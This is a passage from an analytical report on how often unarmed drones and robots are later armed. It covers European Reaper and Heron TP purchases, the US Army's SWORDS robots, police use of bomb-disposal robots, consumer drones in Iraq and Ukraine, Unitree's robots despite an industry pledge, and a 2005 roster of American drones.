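The median of the six intervals for arming is about five years. The intervals don't measure how likely arming is, because the table leaves out every aircraft that stayed unarmed.

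The selection also makes the typical interval look shorter than it is, because a list of completed changes leaves out slow ones that have yet to happen. A historian compiling the same table in 1963 would have left out the C-47, which had by then served as a transport through the Second World War and the Korean War. The median would have been shorter, and the C-47 would have looked like a good example of an aircraft that stayed unarmed.

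The eight cases in the table are also not fully independent. The Air Force developed the C-130 gunship to succeed the C-47 gunship, and both served in Vietnam, as did the armed UH-1. Four of the six armed types belonged to the United States, which fought often and had a lot of money to spend on modifying aircraft. Estimating how often unarmed aircraft become armed requires a list of cases chosen before anyone knew their outcomes, such as all the countries that bought a particular drone without weapons.

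## How often have countries that bought unarmed drones gone on to arm them?

Seven European states ordered or leased large surveillance drones between about 2007 and 2019. Britain had American approval for weapons almost from the start. Five of the other six later decided to arm their drones, and the sixth, Spain, had not confirmed such a decision by August 2023. Only Britain and France have publicly reported a strike.

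Five of the seven bought the MQ-9A Reaper, General Atomics' larger successor to its Predator. Belgium bought a newer version, the MQ-9B SkyGuardian, and Germany leased the Heron TP from Israel Aerospace Industries.

| Buyer and drone | Contract | First service | Decision to arm | First armed flight | First strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Reaper | By 2007 | 2007 | By 2007 | 2008 | 2008 |
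| Italy, Reaper | 2008 | About 2011 | Asked for US consent in 2012, announced funding in 2021 | Not announced | None reported |
| France, Reaper | 2013 | 2014 | 2017 | 2019 | December 2019 |
| Spain, Reaper | Requested 2015 | About 2020 | None confirmed by August 2023 | None reported | None reported |
| Netherlands, Reaper | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 20 August 2026, with practice munitions | None reported |
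| Germany, Heron TP | 2018 | April 2025 | April 2022 | None reported | None reported |
| Belgium, SkyGuardian | 2019 | 2025 | 2025 | None reported | None reported |

Britain is a marginal case for this table because it owned Reapers for hardly any time without planning to arm them. The United States approved an armed sale in 2007, the year British crews began flying the aircraft over Afghanistan.

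France is a clearer case. It used its Reapers for about five years to watch armed groups in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara. AIN's *France Arms Its Reapers* described them in 2019 as still limited to surveillance while the weapons were being added, and France carried out its first strike with them in Mali that December. By June 2026 the French air force was also training to use them against other drones. Askanews' *La Francia presenta la sua dotazione di droni anti-drone Reaper* (2026) describes a Reaper taking off for this role with a Hellfire, a missile designed for ground targets.

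### Germany

The German air force began flying an unarmed drone, the Heron 1, over Afghanistan in 2010. In 2014 parliament began to debate whether German drones should carry weapons. The defence ministry announced in July 2016 that it wanted to lease five of the larger Heron TPs, and parliamentary committees approved the lease on 13 June 2018. According to Army Recognition's *Germany to invest EUR 152 Mn to arm its MALE Heron TP* (2022), the contract allowed only unarmed reconnaissance.

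The lease also paid to prepare the drones for weapons, in case Germany later decided to arm them. Forum DL21's *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020), a briefing from the left wing of the Social Democratic Party (SPD), lists €50 million for this in a deal worth at least €897 million. The German government confirmed in *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, its December 2022 answer to a parliamentary question, that every leased aircraft could carry weapons. The Heron TP also has a laser designator, as the Predator did over Kosovo, so it could support targeting even if it never carried a missile.

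Parliament kept the decision on missiles for itself, and its committees required a separate proposal before any purchase. The governing parties had agreed to wait for a full legal, constitutional and ethical assessment. The defence ministry held public discussions and in July 2020 reported in favour of arming the drones. At the end of 2020 the SPD, the junior partner in Angela Merkel's government, refused its support, and Olaf Scholz, the SPD finance minister, did not pass the purchase request to the committees. In April 2021 parliament approved Germany's share of the Eurodrone, a larger European aircraft due around the end of the decade. The Defense Post's *German Defense Minister Continues to Campaign for Armed Drones* (2021) reports that the coalition had agreed to the aircraft only if it was unarmed.

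Scholz became chancellor that December, leading a coalition with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats. Their agreement accepted armed drones, with restrictions. On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the budget committee approved €152.6 million for 140 missiles (80 for operations and 60 for training), along with training and maintenance.

Overt Defense's *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement* lists the conditions in the draft resolution. Parliament had to explicitly approve the use of armed drones for a deployment, and the operators had to work from the area of operations. The government also had to write binding principles for using the drones, which both the defence and foreign affairs committees had to approve.

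The German constitution already requires parliament's consent before armed forces deploy abroad, so the first condition mainly prevented a government from adding missiles to a mission without parliament voting on them specifically. The second confirmed existing German practice. The third was new and let parliament hold up use of the weapons after it had paid for them. The opposition Christian Democrats welcomed the missiles but disliked the restrictions, which Frei (2022), in *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*, called a declaration of mistrust in the armed forces.

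In December 2022 the German government expected a first armed capability by mid-2024. In July 2024 the drones were still unarmed and the binding principles had not reached parliament. Defense Magazine's *Killing with a joystick is bad* (2024) quotes the Christian Democrat Ingo Gädechens as saying that "absolutely nothing is happening", while the government kept replying that ministries were still coordinating the text. Wall's *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP* reports that the air force instead attributed the delay to the military situation in Israel, where the manufacturer is based and German crews trained. The two explanations are compatible, since the missing principles prevented armed use and the war slowed work on the capability.

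Shephard's *Germany green-lights Israel’s use of Heron TP combat UAV on Hamas* reports that in October 2023 Germany allowed Israel to fly two German Heron TPs in the campaign against Hamas. Israel had used its own Heron TPs in combat for years. The reported permission does not establish that Israel used the German aircraft to find or attack targets, but if it did, they took on a lethal role under Israel's rules before Germany had settled its own.

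German crews flew the Heron TP's first operational mission in April 2025, watching the Baltic Sea for sabotage of undersea cables, as March-Anzeiger's *Deutsche Heron-Drohne hat über Ostsee ersten Einsatz* (2025) reported. Parliament had approved missiles for the drone three years earlier. On 4 November 2026, more than four years after that first vote, the budget committee approved a supplementary purchase to arm the fleet. The purchase will make armed operation possible, according to CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026).

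### The Netherlands

The Dutch defence ministry began its drone project in 2011 and in 2018 signed a contract for four Reapers, to be used only for intelligence and surveillance. The aircraft arrived in April 2022 and began flying reconnaissance missions. A policy paper published that year proposed arming them, and the ministry put the plan to parliament in spring 2023. *Netherlands flies armed MQ-9A for first time* (Barton, 2026) gives 23 March as the date of the letter to parliament, while *Netherlands to arm Reaper UAVs* (Jennings) gives 23 May for the announcement.

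The ministry said there had been no need for weapons in 2011, but threats had changed and the aircraft now had to protect Dutch troops. It also wanted to shorten reaction times when ground forces were deployed, which was General Jumper's reason for arming the Predator. This explanation fits equally well whether the ministry really changed its mind or had kept the option open from the start.

Dutch attack helicopters already carried Hellfire missiles, so the air force was familiar with one of the weapons planned for its Reapers. It also planned to add laser-guided bombs, and estimated the total cost at €100 million to €250 million. C4ISRNET reported that the government doubled its order to eight Reapers at the same time. The first munitions were supposed to be ready by 2025, with full capability in 2028.

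A Dutch Reaper first flew with munitions on 20 August 2026. It carried practice rounds, and flights with live ones were to follow. The Netherlands had decided to arm its Reapers after about a year of service, and this flight came more than three years after that decision. Big Safari had armed the Predator, which was less suited to carrying weapons, in eight months, but the Dutch were working through normal procurement and had no equivalent of the American hunt for Osama bin Laden.

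### Belgium

Belgium bought its SkyGuardian drones in 2019. The general staff recommended arming them, but Alexander De Croo's government refused, largely because left-leaning parties objected on ethical grounds. Belga's *Belgium moves ahead with plans to arm its SkyGuardian drones* reports that the officers argued armed drones were legally and ethically no different from the F-16 fighters Belgium already flew.

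Belgium still refused to arm its drones after Russia invaded Ukraine. In August 2023, C4ISRNET reported that many Belgian officials remained opposed. Bart De Wever's coalition took office in early 2025 and endorsed a resolution by Peter Buysrogge, of De Wever's party, the N-VA, in favour of arming the drones. In August 2025 the government repeated that they would gather intelligence only, "for the time being". By the end of the year, parliament's defence procurement committee had approved a tender to arm them.

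Belgium's six years of refusing to arm its drones are therefore weaker evidence of restraint than they seem. The defence minister presented the SkyGuardian at Florennes air base only in September 2025, so for nearly all of that period Belgium was not yet flying the aircraft, and the refusal did not limit the air force's operations.

The manufacturer, General Atomics, has also made the drone easier to arm. Analisi Difesa's *A Farnborough MBDA e General Atomics hanno annunciato l’integrazione del missile SPEAR* (2026) reports that engineers have fitted Brimstone, a missile from the European company MBDA, to Britain's version of the MQ-9B. MBDA and General Atomics have agreed to add a second, longer-range missile called SPEAR. Belgium can choose a weapon that another air force has already paid to test on the same type of aircraft.

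### American consent and the Italian Reapers

A country that wants to arm its Reapers needs the American government's approval as well as its own parliament's, because the weapons kits and most of the munitions come from the United States. The American government notifies Congress of a proposed sale, and Congress can block or change it. *U.S. Prepares to Arm Italian Drones* (Kimball, 2015) puts the review period at 30 days. Under a policy announced in February 2015, buyers must promise to follow international humanitarian and human rights law and to use the weapons only where international law permits force.

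This consent was hard to get. Before 2015 the United States had approved armed drones only for Britain, in 2007, and France, in 2011. It had turned down Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Italy bought four Reapers in 2008 and two more in 2009. It first asked to arm them in 2012 and received approval in November 2015, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weapons Approved for Italian MQ-9s*. The proposed $129.6 million package included 156 Hellfires, 120 guided bombs and the equipment to carry them. Italy said the weapons would make its drones more flexible and protect its deployed forces.

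Nothing more happened publicly until 2021, when Italy announced $69 million over seven years for arming its Reapers and signed a contract to modernise the fleet. Italy's wait after American approval was about twice as long as its wait to get it. Similarly, France's Reapers were still unarmed eight years after the approval that Kimball reports. A buyer needs American consent before it can arm an American drone, but whether and when it then does so depends on money and domestic politics.

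Italy probably now has a working armed drone, though it has said little about it. The Aviationist's *Italy Orders Two More MQ-9A Block 5 Drones* (2026) treats a 2024 American sales notice, which states that Italy already had Reapers "with strike capabilities", as confirmation that Italy had armed them. But an Italian parliamentary document released in December 2025 describes a planned purchase that includes fitting weapon components to Reapers already in service. Perhaps only some of the fleet was ready, or "strike capabilities" meant that the aircraft were prepared for weapons Italy had not yet installed.

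Even Italy's latest order became public through the manufacturer, General Atomics, which announced in September 2026 that the country had ordered two more Reapers and praised its surveillance missions. The Italian defence ministry had not released the news, according to Analisi Difesa's *L’Aeronautica italiana ordina due nuovi droni MQ-9A Block 5 Reaper* (2026). The new aircraft will replace one lost over Libya in 2019 and one that an Iranian attack destroyed in Kuwait in March 2026. Zazoom's *Cosa sappiamo del drone dell’Aeronautica Militare italiana distrutto dall’Iran* (2026) reports that Italy had left the drone in Kuwait at its base to avoid appearing involved in the conflict with Iran. A government this cautious about appearances may own an armed drone for a long time without using its weapons.

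Germany did not need American consent for the Heron TP, but it did depend on Israel, and a war there disrupted its plans even though no one refused a sale.

### The case for arming and the case against

The German debate produced the fullest statement of both positions. BMVg's *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2020), the defence ministry's report on the public discussions, supports armed drones mainly to protect soldiers. Its main example is the attack on the German camp at Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 31 August 2019. Soldiers watched through an unarmed Heron 1 as Taliban fighters set up launchers and fired eight rockets, four of which landed inside the camp. The ministry argues that an armed drone could have hit the launchers immediately.

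The example supports the ministry's case less clearly than the ministry suggests. Nobody in the camp was hurt, which the report credits to the unarmed drone's warning. Critics also said that no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014. But a warning doesn't stop further rocket fire, and drone crews described the strain of being "condemned to watch" while their comrades came under attack.

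The ministry argues that a drone is legally a platform like any other aircraft. Parliament authorises the mission, the same rules of engagement apply, and a commander approves each shot through much the same procedure as for a Tornado jet. The Belgian general staff makes the same point by comparing drones with the F-16.

Opponents mostly worried about how often governments would use force. They argued that a state that can attack without risking a pilot will attack more readily, and that people on the ground will bear more of the danger. Opposition members put a version of this argument to the German federal government, predicting more lethal missions if armed drones patrolled constantly and could fire as soon as something happened. SWP (2020), a Berlin think tank, also records fears that armed drones would weaken the barrier against illegal targeted killing and open the way to autonomous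 weapons.

The legal equivalence of drones and jets doesn't resolve this worry, because two weapons can be subject to the same law and still be used at very different rates. The ministry itself argued for drones because they stay overhead for hours and react faster than a jet called from elsewhere, which is what the opponents feared. It had better replies to other objections. German crews normally work in the country where the mission takes place, so they are less detached than crews in Nevada, and the ministry ruled out extrajudicial killing and fully autonomous weapons.

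To tell whether armed drones lead countries to use force more often, we would need to compare how often countries used force in similar missions with and without them. These seven buyers don't yet allow that comparison, because only two have fired, both during long campaigns abroad, and the rest have had little or no time with a working weapon.

### What changed the votes

The arguments seem to have changed few votes. The German ministry set out its full case in July 2020, but the SPD still refused to support arming drones that December. Belgian officers made the F-16 comparison to one government, which rejected it, and the next government acted on the same advice.

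Germany's SPD accepted armed drones in the coalition agreement of late 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the invasion can't explain the party's change of position. The war probably made the April vote quicker and easier, though. In a statement carried by DefenceTalk, the defence ministry said the attack had "fundamentally changed" European security, and Nienaber (2022) describes the missile purchase as part of a wider shift that the invasion triggered.

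A new coalition partner doesn't explain the SPD's agreement well either. The Free Democrats wanted armed drones, and Shephard's *German armed UAV plans spiked by parliament* reports that parliament had rejected their earlier motion for them. But the Christian Democrats, the SPD's previous partner, had wanted armed drones too. One difference is that the SPD now led the government and could write the conditions. It may have been able to agree because of the restrictions, which its opponents called mistrust.

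The change of government explains Belgium's shift toward arming its drones much better than Russia's invasion of Ukraine does, because De Croo's coalition did not change its position after the invasion. The Dutch case fits the invasion best, since the Netherlands' weapons plan appeared in 2022 and cited a worse threat. Italy asked for weapons in 2012 and France decided to arm its drones in 2017, so the invasion cannot explain either step.

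The stated reasons also changed with events. In 2020 the German ministry cited camps in Afghanistan and convoys in Mali. By November 2026, after the Afghanistan mission had ended, it justified the same weapons as a contribution to deterrence and the defence of NATO. Buysrogge cited Iranian drones. The armed forces in Germany and Belgium had wanted the weapons well before these events, which suggests the events helped them win an argument they were already making.

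### Why the cases count for less than they seem to

All of these aircraft could carry weapons when the buyers chose them. A current Reaper can carry 3,750 pounds externally, far more than the early Predator could. Germany's defence ministry told a soldier in a 2020 online question session that arming the Heron TP would mean buying and certifying weapons and training people to use them, which is expensive and slow but doesn't require a redesign. The purchases therefore show how long governments leave an available option unused, but they are a poor guide to equipment that wasn't built to carry weapons.

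The buyers also did not act independently. The Netherlands worked with France on one of its bombs, and with Italy, France and Spain on software that lets the current Reaper use other guided weapons. Once one air force has solved a technical problem, the next can arm its drones more cheaply. Politicians could also point to allies that already had armed drones. The five decisions to arm are therefore weaker evidence than five independent decisions would be. The invasion of Ukraine weakens the evidence further, because it affected all the undecided buyers at the same time.

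Spain, the one apparent holdout, also took part in the shared weapons software effort, and in July 2023 its government approved the purchase of 27 smaller Airbus drones that can fly armed missions. Spain could thus acquire armed drones while its Reapers stay unarmed. If we counted only armed Reapers, Spain would then look restrained even though it had become a country with armed drones.

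## What happened to machines built for rescue, bomb disposal and delivery?

The European drone buyers chose aircraft that could already carry missiles. Most bomb-disposal robots, cargo robots and consumer drones were not designed to carry weapons, so they are a better test of whether machines built for harmless work end up armed. The results vary widely. The US Army armed three of its thousands of ground robots and sent them to Iraq, but apparently never fired their weapons. Islamic State and both armies in Ukraine turned consumer drones into weapons. China's army has shown armed walking robots made by a company that had pledged not to weaponise its robots.

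### TALON and SWORDS

The TALON is a small tracked robot that soldiers steer remotely by video. The US military had used it since 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, and in Iraq soldiers used it mainly to deal with roadside bombs. Its manufacturer, Foster-Miller, worked with Army engineers on SWORDS, a version armed with a light machine gun. To fire the gun, an operator up to half a mile away had to identify a target on the video and press a button.

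The Army kept missing its dates for deploying SWORDS. In December 2004 officials said soldiers might have armed robots early the next year, and in January 2005 the Los Angeles Times reported a plan to send 18 to Iraq that spring. A year later, DVIDS's *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* described the robots as still in field tests. Three reached Iraq in June 2007. In *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the Naval War College, Shay (2010) writes that the Army stopped the trial before the robots had fired a shot.

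Senior Army leaders thought the robots too unsafe for combat missions and kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags in Iraq, Magnuson reports in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller complained that the Army might as well have put the gun on a tripod. Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, said the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, he said, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed an "urgent needs" request, which had sped up development but left less room for thorough engineering.

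Big Safari had armed the Predator in a similar hurry, so haste alone doesn't explain the failure. SWORDS, however, would have worked right beside American troops, while a fault in a Predator's missile launcher would usually have happened far from them. Fahey also feared that one bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years, so even officials who wanted the weapon had a reason to hold it back.

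The Army also cited a lack of funding. It had approved 80 more robots, but in August 2007 *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* quoted a spokesman who said limited funds were delaying them. But Magnuson found that the responsible office had not asked for the money. Eighty small robots were a minor expense for an army at war, so the lack of funding probably reflected senior officers' doubts as much as a tight budget. According to Shay, soldiers in ground combat were keener on the robots.

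Arming a ground robot also brought less benefit than arming the Predator. A Predator crew might have had no other weapon within range, but troops with rifles were already close to any robot that found an enemy, because its operator had to stay nearby. Concrete and steel block the robot's radio signals, which limits the distance in a town to a few dozen yards. Control by satellite from another continent would not work either, because of the delay. Shay calculates that video takes about a quarter of a second to reach an operator in the United States, and the command takes as long to return. In that half second, a robot moving at three feet per second would travel another 18 inches, possibly into a bomb.

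The main argument for SWORDS was that a robot under fire could shoot back while its operator stayed behind cover. Shay accepts that this might save soldiers' lives but opposes using armed robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. She argues that they would make unlawful attacks on civilians more likely, damage a campaign that depended on winning over the population, and conflict with the ethics of the military profession. She also doubts they would save manpower, since each robot needed its own operator.

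Shay reports that the US military had deployed at least 6,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the three SWORDS were at most 0.05% of them. The U.S. Army's *How many robots does it take?* gives a similar figure of more than 7,000 robots bought over a little more than a decade. The TALON programme still counts as drift under the counting rules, by decision and arguably by capability, but not by use. QinetiQ, which had bought Foster-Miller, later built a successor to SWORDS with a larger machine gun and four grenade launchers.

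SWORDS was one of several attempts to use these machines as weapons. The Intercept (2016), citing the military analyst Peter Singer, reported a few cases in which troops had improvised lethal attacks with surveillance or safety robots. Improvised uses don't appear in budgets or contracts, so the true number may be higher.

### Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

Police carried out the best-documented killing with a bomb-disposal robot. On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot dead five officers and wounded seven at a protest in Dallas. After hours of gunfire and failed negotiation, the police chief, David Brown, ordered a plan to stop him without endangering more officers. Police then used a robot to place an explosive near him, and the blast killed him. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James 2016), a briefing for Congress, cites reports that American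 police had never before killed a suspect this way.

The department had bought the robot in 2008 for about $151,000, Brown said in remarks carried by AlterNet (2016). It therefore served for eight years without killing anyone. Then, in one night, the police decided to kill with it, made it able to do so, and used it. They needed no new machine or development programme, so an inspector looking for gun mounts or missile contracts would have had no warning.

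The Dallas police also faced a much easier engineering problem than the Army. Their robot had to work only once, and they could accept losing it, whereas SWORDS had to be safe on every patrol with friendly soldiers nearby.

The argument over the Dallas killing resembled the German one over armed drones. Critics feared that distance would make lethal force too easy and weaken the incentive to negotiate, while others compared the robot to a sniper's rifle. James also records a prediction that police would seldom repeat the tactic. Consistent with that prediction, the Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) reported six years later that police departments had rarely used robots to confront or kill suspects, though they had many available. The Pentagon alone had transferred 479 bomb-disposal robots to police between 2006 and 2014.

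In San Francisco, the public debated lethal police robots before the police had used one. A California law requires police forces to get local approval for certain equipment, including equipment they already own. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the department had acquired its robots between 2010 and 2017, had armed none of them and had no plans to add guns. But it wanted permission to use them with explosives in extreme circumstances, if one of three senior officers agreed.

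San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022 to let police use robots for lethal force. After protests, the board voted unanimously on 6 December to ban lethal use for the time being. It sent the question back to a committee, so the board could still allow such use later. Police in nearby Oakland had wanted to put shotguns on robots, but chose pepper spray instead after public opposition.

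The San Francisco police said they had never had a policy on using force with robots, although they had owned some for up to twelve years. The state law made the city set one in advance. The ban might not hold in an emergency like the one in Dallas, where officers improvised under fire. The count excludes both cases because they involve police rather than militaries, but many armies own similar machines.

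### Consumer and farm drones

Islamic State was using consumer drones to film Syrian military positions in 2014. About two years later, in October 2016, a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and within months the group was dropping small munitions from drones on Iraqi troops around Mosul.

How long commercial drones took to become lethal in Ukraine depends on which lethal role one counts. Volunteers began flying them for observation over the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, in 2014, and drones there soon helped artillery crews find targets. Bombing from small commercial drones became routine for both armies only after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian forces also dropped bombs from large multi-rotor drones like those that farmers use to spray crops. Troops use the same type of aircraft to deliver food, water and ammunition.

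These cases show how little a product's original purpose matters once fighters can buy it in a shop. Islamic State had no air force, so even a crude flying weapon gave it something new. Ukraine and Russia each needed far more aircraft than their arms industries could supply at first. None of these cases belongs in the count of benign programmes, because Islamic State gave no assurance that its drones would stay harmless, and the counting rules exclude drones bought to direct artillery.

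The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, tried to limit the military use of its products. In 2017 it extended its software's no-fly zones to cover much of Iraq and Syria, and in April 2022 it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. Both countries' armies kept obtaining DJI drones through other sellers.

### Supply and evacuation robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian troops use ground robots to carry supplies to forward positions and bring back the wounded. Drones watch and attack the roads near the front, so sending a robot can spare a driver or a stretcher party a dangerous trip. Soldiers have also mounted machine guns on some ground robots and loaded others with explosives.

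A single model of robot can do several of these jobs or carry a weapon, so an observer who knows the model still cannot tell whether a particular robot is armed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classifies the Estonian THeMIS robot as an artillery vehicle and notes that it has been used in battle in Ukraine. But its manufacturer, Milrem, announced in 2022 that it would supply Ukraine with 14 THeMIS robots for evacuating casualties and clearing routes.

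As with the cargo planes, the armed share depends on what is counted. Suppose an army has ten robot models, four of which have an armed version, but 90 of every 100 missions carry supplies or casualties. Then 40% of models have an armed version, but at most 10% of missions are armed. These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be worked out from examples like THeMIS. A supply mission may also deliver shells to a gun crew, which is not a lethal role, just as refuelling the jets in the Zarqawi strike was not. But a robot that alternates between carrying ammunition and casualties does not qualify for the legal protection of hospital ships and medical aircraft.

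Ukraine had stronger reasons to accept an unreliable armed robot than the US Army did in 2007. Ukraine was fighting for survival and short of infantry, so if it didn't use a faulty robot, it often had to put a soldier in the same exposed position. The US Army had plenty of other weapons in Iraq and could leave three robots behind sandbags without much effect on the war. Fahey, who feared a 10-to-20-year setback, was also assuming that the army had years to spare.

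But the Dallas police were not fighting a war of survival, and they used their robot within hours. The timing seems to depend more on whether an organisation's own people are under immediate threat than on whether the country is at war. Armies at peace can still develop the capability, as the walking robots show.

### The robot makers' pledge

On 6 October 2022 six companies published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree (Crowe 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*). Several make walking robots, including four-legged "robot dogs". Customers had already put guns on some of these companies' robots and posted videos of them.

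In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the signatories pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software for them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They added that they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The letter includes no penalty for breaking the pledge and no commitment to disable a robot that a customer has armed.

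Militaries armed Unitree robots soon afterwards. Kharon, a company that investigates sanctions and trade risks, reports that US Marines fitted one with a rocket launcher and tested it in November 2023. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree robots in an exercise with Cambodia, and a soldier said that they could replace people in reconnaissance and strikes. A Chinese army video from April 2025 showed a robot with the logo of Unitree's Go2 model firing a rifle at a target. That July a vocational college in Chongqing displayed two armed Unitree robots, which students, staff and a military training team had prepared together.

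Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that Chinese state television showed an armed Unitree robot accompanying troops. Udinmwen (2026), in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reports that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W appeared in joint drills in Mongolia weeks before the company unveiled the model. If that order is right, someone in the military had the robot before ordinary customers did, which would be hard to explain as a resale. However, this is a trade-press account of a brief appearance, and the robot in the drills may have been a similar model.

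Unitree did not make all of the armed walking robots in these exercises. In *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, Younten (2026) traces Chinese forces' use of walking robots near the Indian border and distinguishes Unitree's machines from the "Robot Wolf", a military model made by the state-owned China South Industries Group. In a March 2025 drill, a Robot Wolf carried an assault rifle while a Unitree Go2 handled supplies and scouting. Younten lists eight dated exercises, tests and demonstrations between September 2024 and April 2026. Four included armed robots, one included a robot with a disorienting sound device, and three involved only supply or reconnaissance work.

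That is a high share of armed robots for an army at peace on that border, but the examples came from state media and army accounts, and armed robots make more striking footage than robots carrying rations. The exercises are evidence of capability, but weak evidence of everyday use. In 2024 India had about 100 robot dogs on its side of the border for surveillance and supply, and its army was already considering whether to arm them.

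### Did Unitree break the pledge?

There is no public evidence that Unitree itself fitted a weapon to a robot. ThePrint (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company denied supplying the Chinese army. Younten writes that Unitree confirmed supplying army units through universities with military links. But Kharon, which investigated the university sales in detail, reports only that Unitree says it does not sell to the military and that the company did not answer Kharon's questions. Younten's claim that Unitree confirmed the supply is therefore doubtful.

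Unitree's record looks worst on its promise to review customers' plans. Kharon found that at least eight of its university customers held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may not have seen the documents, and it had promised to review plans only "when possible". Still, a company seriously checking for weapons work should have looked closely at a university known for weapons research. Unitree probably either did no real review or ignored what it found.

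Later evidence strengthens the case that Unitree has military connections, but doesn't show who attached the guns. Kharon has linked Unitree's network of partners to a robot wolf built for the army. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies it believes are aiding China's military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). Unitree may be unable to fully explain its position, because Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 restrict what anyone may publish about the armed forces.

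A robot maker has most of its control before the sale, when it can ask what a customer wants the machine for and refuse to supply it. Afterwards it may not even know who owns the robot. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots between 2023 and 2025. Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, compared with about $75,000 for Boston Dynamics' Spot, so careful checks on each buyer would be expensive relative to the price. Unitree would have lost little by refusing to sell to a weapons university, but it could not realistically have tracked every robot through every resale. AI suppliers that run their models on their own servers keep more control, because they can write limits into their terms of use and cut off a customer who breaks them.

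The US Army had even less control over what became of its research. Martina reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on advances in walking that the Army Research Laboratory and other American military programmes had paid for. Chinese troops later armed these robots.

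## Which reconnaissance and logistics systems stayed unarmed, and what stopped them?

Most of the drone types the United States had in 2005 have no known history of carrying weapons. The *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005) is useful for checking this because it lists everything from the Predator to a four-pound drone that soldiers throw by hand, and it was compiled before anyone could know which types the services would arm later.

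### A roster of American drones

The list below covers the 23 aircraft types in the roadmap's catalogue that were flying by early 2005. It leaves out airships and the experimental aircraft that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was still developing.

| Outcome | Types | Number and share |
|---|---|---|
| Armed from the start | Predator B (the Reaper) | 1 (4%) |
| Armed later | Predator, Hunter | 2 (9%) |
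| Tested with weapons, not known to have been fielded with them | Fire Scout, Shadow | 2 (9%) |
| No known weapon | Global Hawk, Pioneer, I-Gnat-ER, Neptune, Maverick, Tern, Mako, SnowGoose, Onyx, Dragon Eye, Desert Hawk, Pointer, Raven, BUSTER, Silver Fox, ScanEagle, Aerosonde, BATCAM | 18 (78%) |

Of the 22 types that began without weapons, the services armed two, or 9%. These were the Predator and the Hunter, an Army reconnaissance drone that flew over the Balkans in 1999 and dropped a guided bomb in combat in Iraq in 2007. The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, fired rockets in a test in 2005, and contractors later dropped small guided munitions from the Shadow.

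The least certain entry is the I-Gnat-ER, a variant of the Predator with hardpoints. If the Army later armed it, the figure would be 3 in 22, or 14%. The roadmap's information ends in early 2005, and a special operations unit could have armed one of the smaller types since then without any public record.

The share is different when measured by number of aircraft. Outside the roadmap's "small" class, manufacturers had delivered roughly 620 aircraft, and about 190 of them (30%) belonged to the three armed types. Including the roughly 2,600 small drones the services planned to own would cut the share to about 6%. Both percentages overstate the share of aircraft with weapons, because the Army had only its newest 18 Hunters built to carry them. The number of small drones then grew. AIN's *Pentagon Issues 25-Year Unmanned Systems Roadmap* (2014) reports that the services had 7,332 hand-launched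 Ravens.

### Too little payload

Carrying capacity separates the armed types from the others fairly well. Of the 22 types, eight could carry at least 200 pounds. The services armed two of those eight and none of the other 14. The 200-pound cutoff is a convenient choice, since the Hunter could carry exactly that much, but any lower cutoff above 75 pounds would group the types the same way, because the next type down, the Pioneer, could carry only 75.

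The Raven drone weighs four pounds and can carry two pounds, far too little for a 100-pound Hellfire missile. A low payload doesn't rule out smaller weapons, since Islamic State dropped munitions from small consumer drones. But the Raven is a worse bomber than those drones because it can't hover over a target. Arming it would also be less useful because the soldiers who launch it usually have rifles, mortars or a radio link to artillery. Soldiers' access to other weapons made a gun on the SWORDS robot less useful too.

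American commanders didn't ask for armed Ravens either. In a 2004 survey published in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's roadmap, they and the services ranked 18 possible missions for each class of drone. Strike came 16th for small drones and fourth for tactical drones, the class that includes the Hunter and the Shadow.

When the Army eventually wanted a small flying weapon, it bought a new one instead of arming the Raven. The Raven's manufacturer, AeroVironment, developed the Switchblade, which a soldier launches from a tube and which destroys itself when it hits the target. Infantry units therefore got an armed drone even though the Raven stayed unarmed. The Raven stayed unarmed more because it was the wrong shape for the job than because of restraint, but it would be classified as a case of restraint in a count by type of drone.

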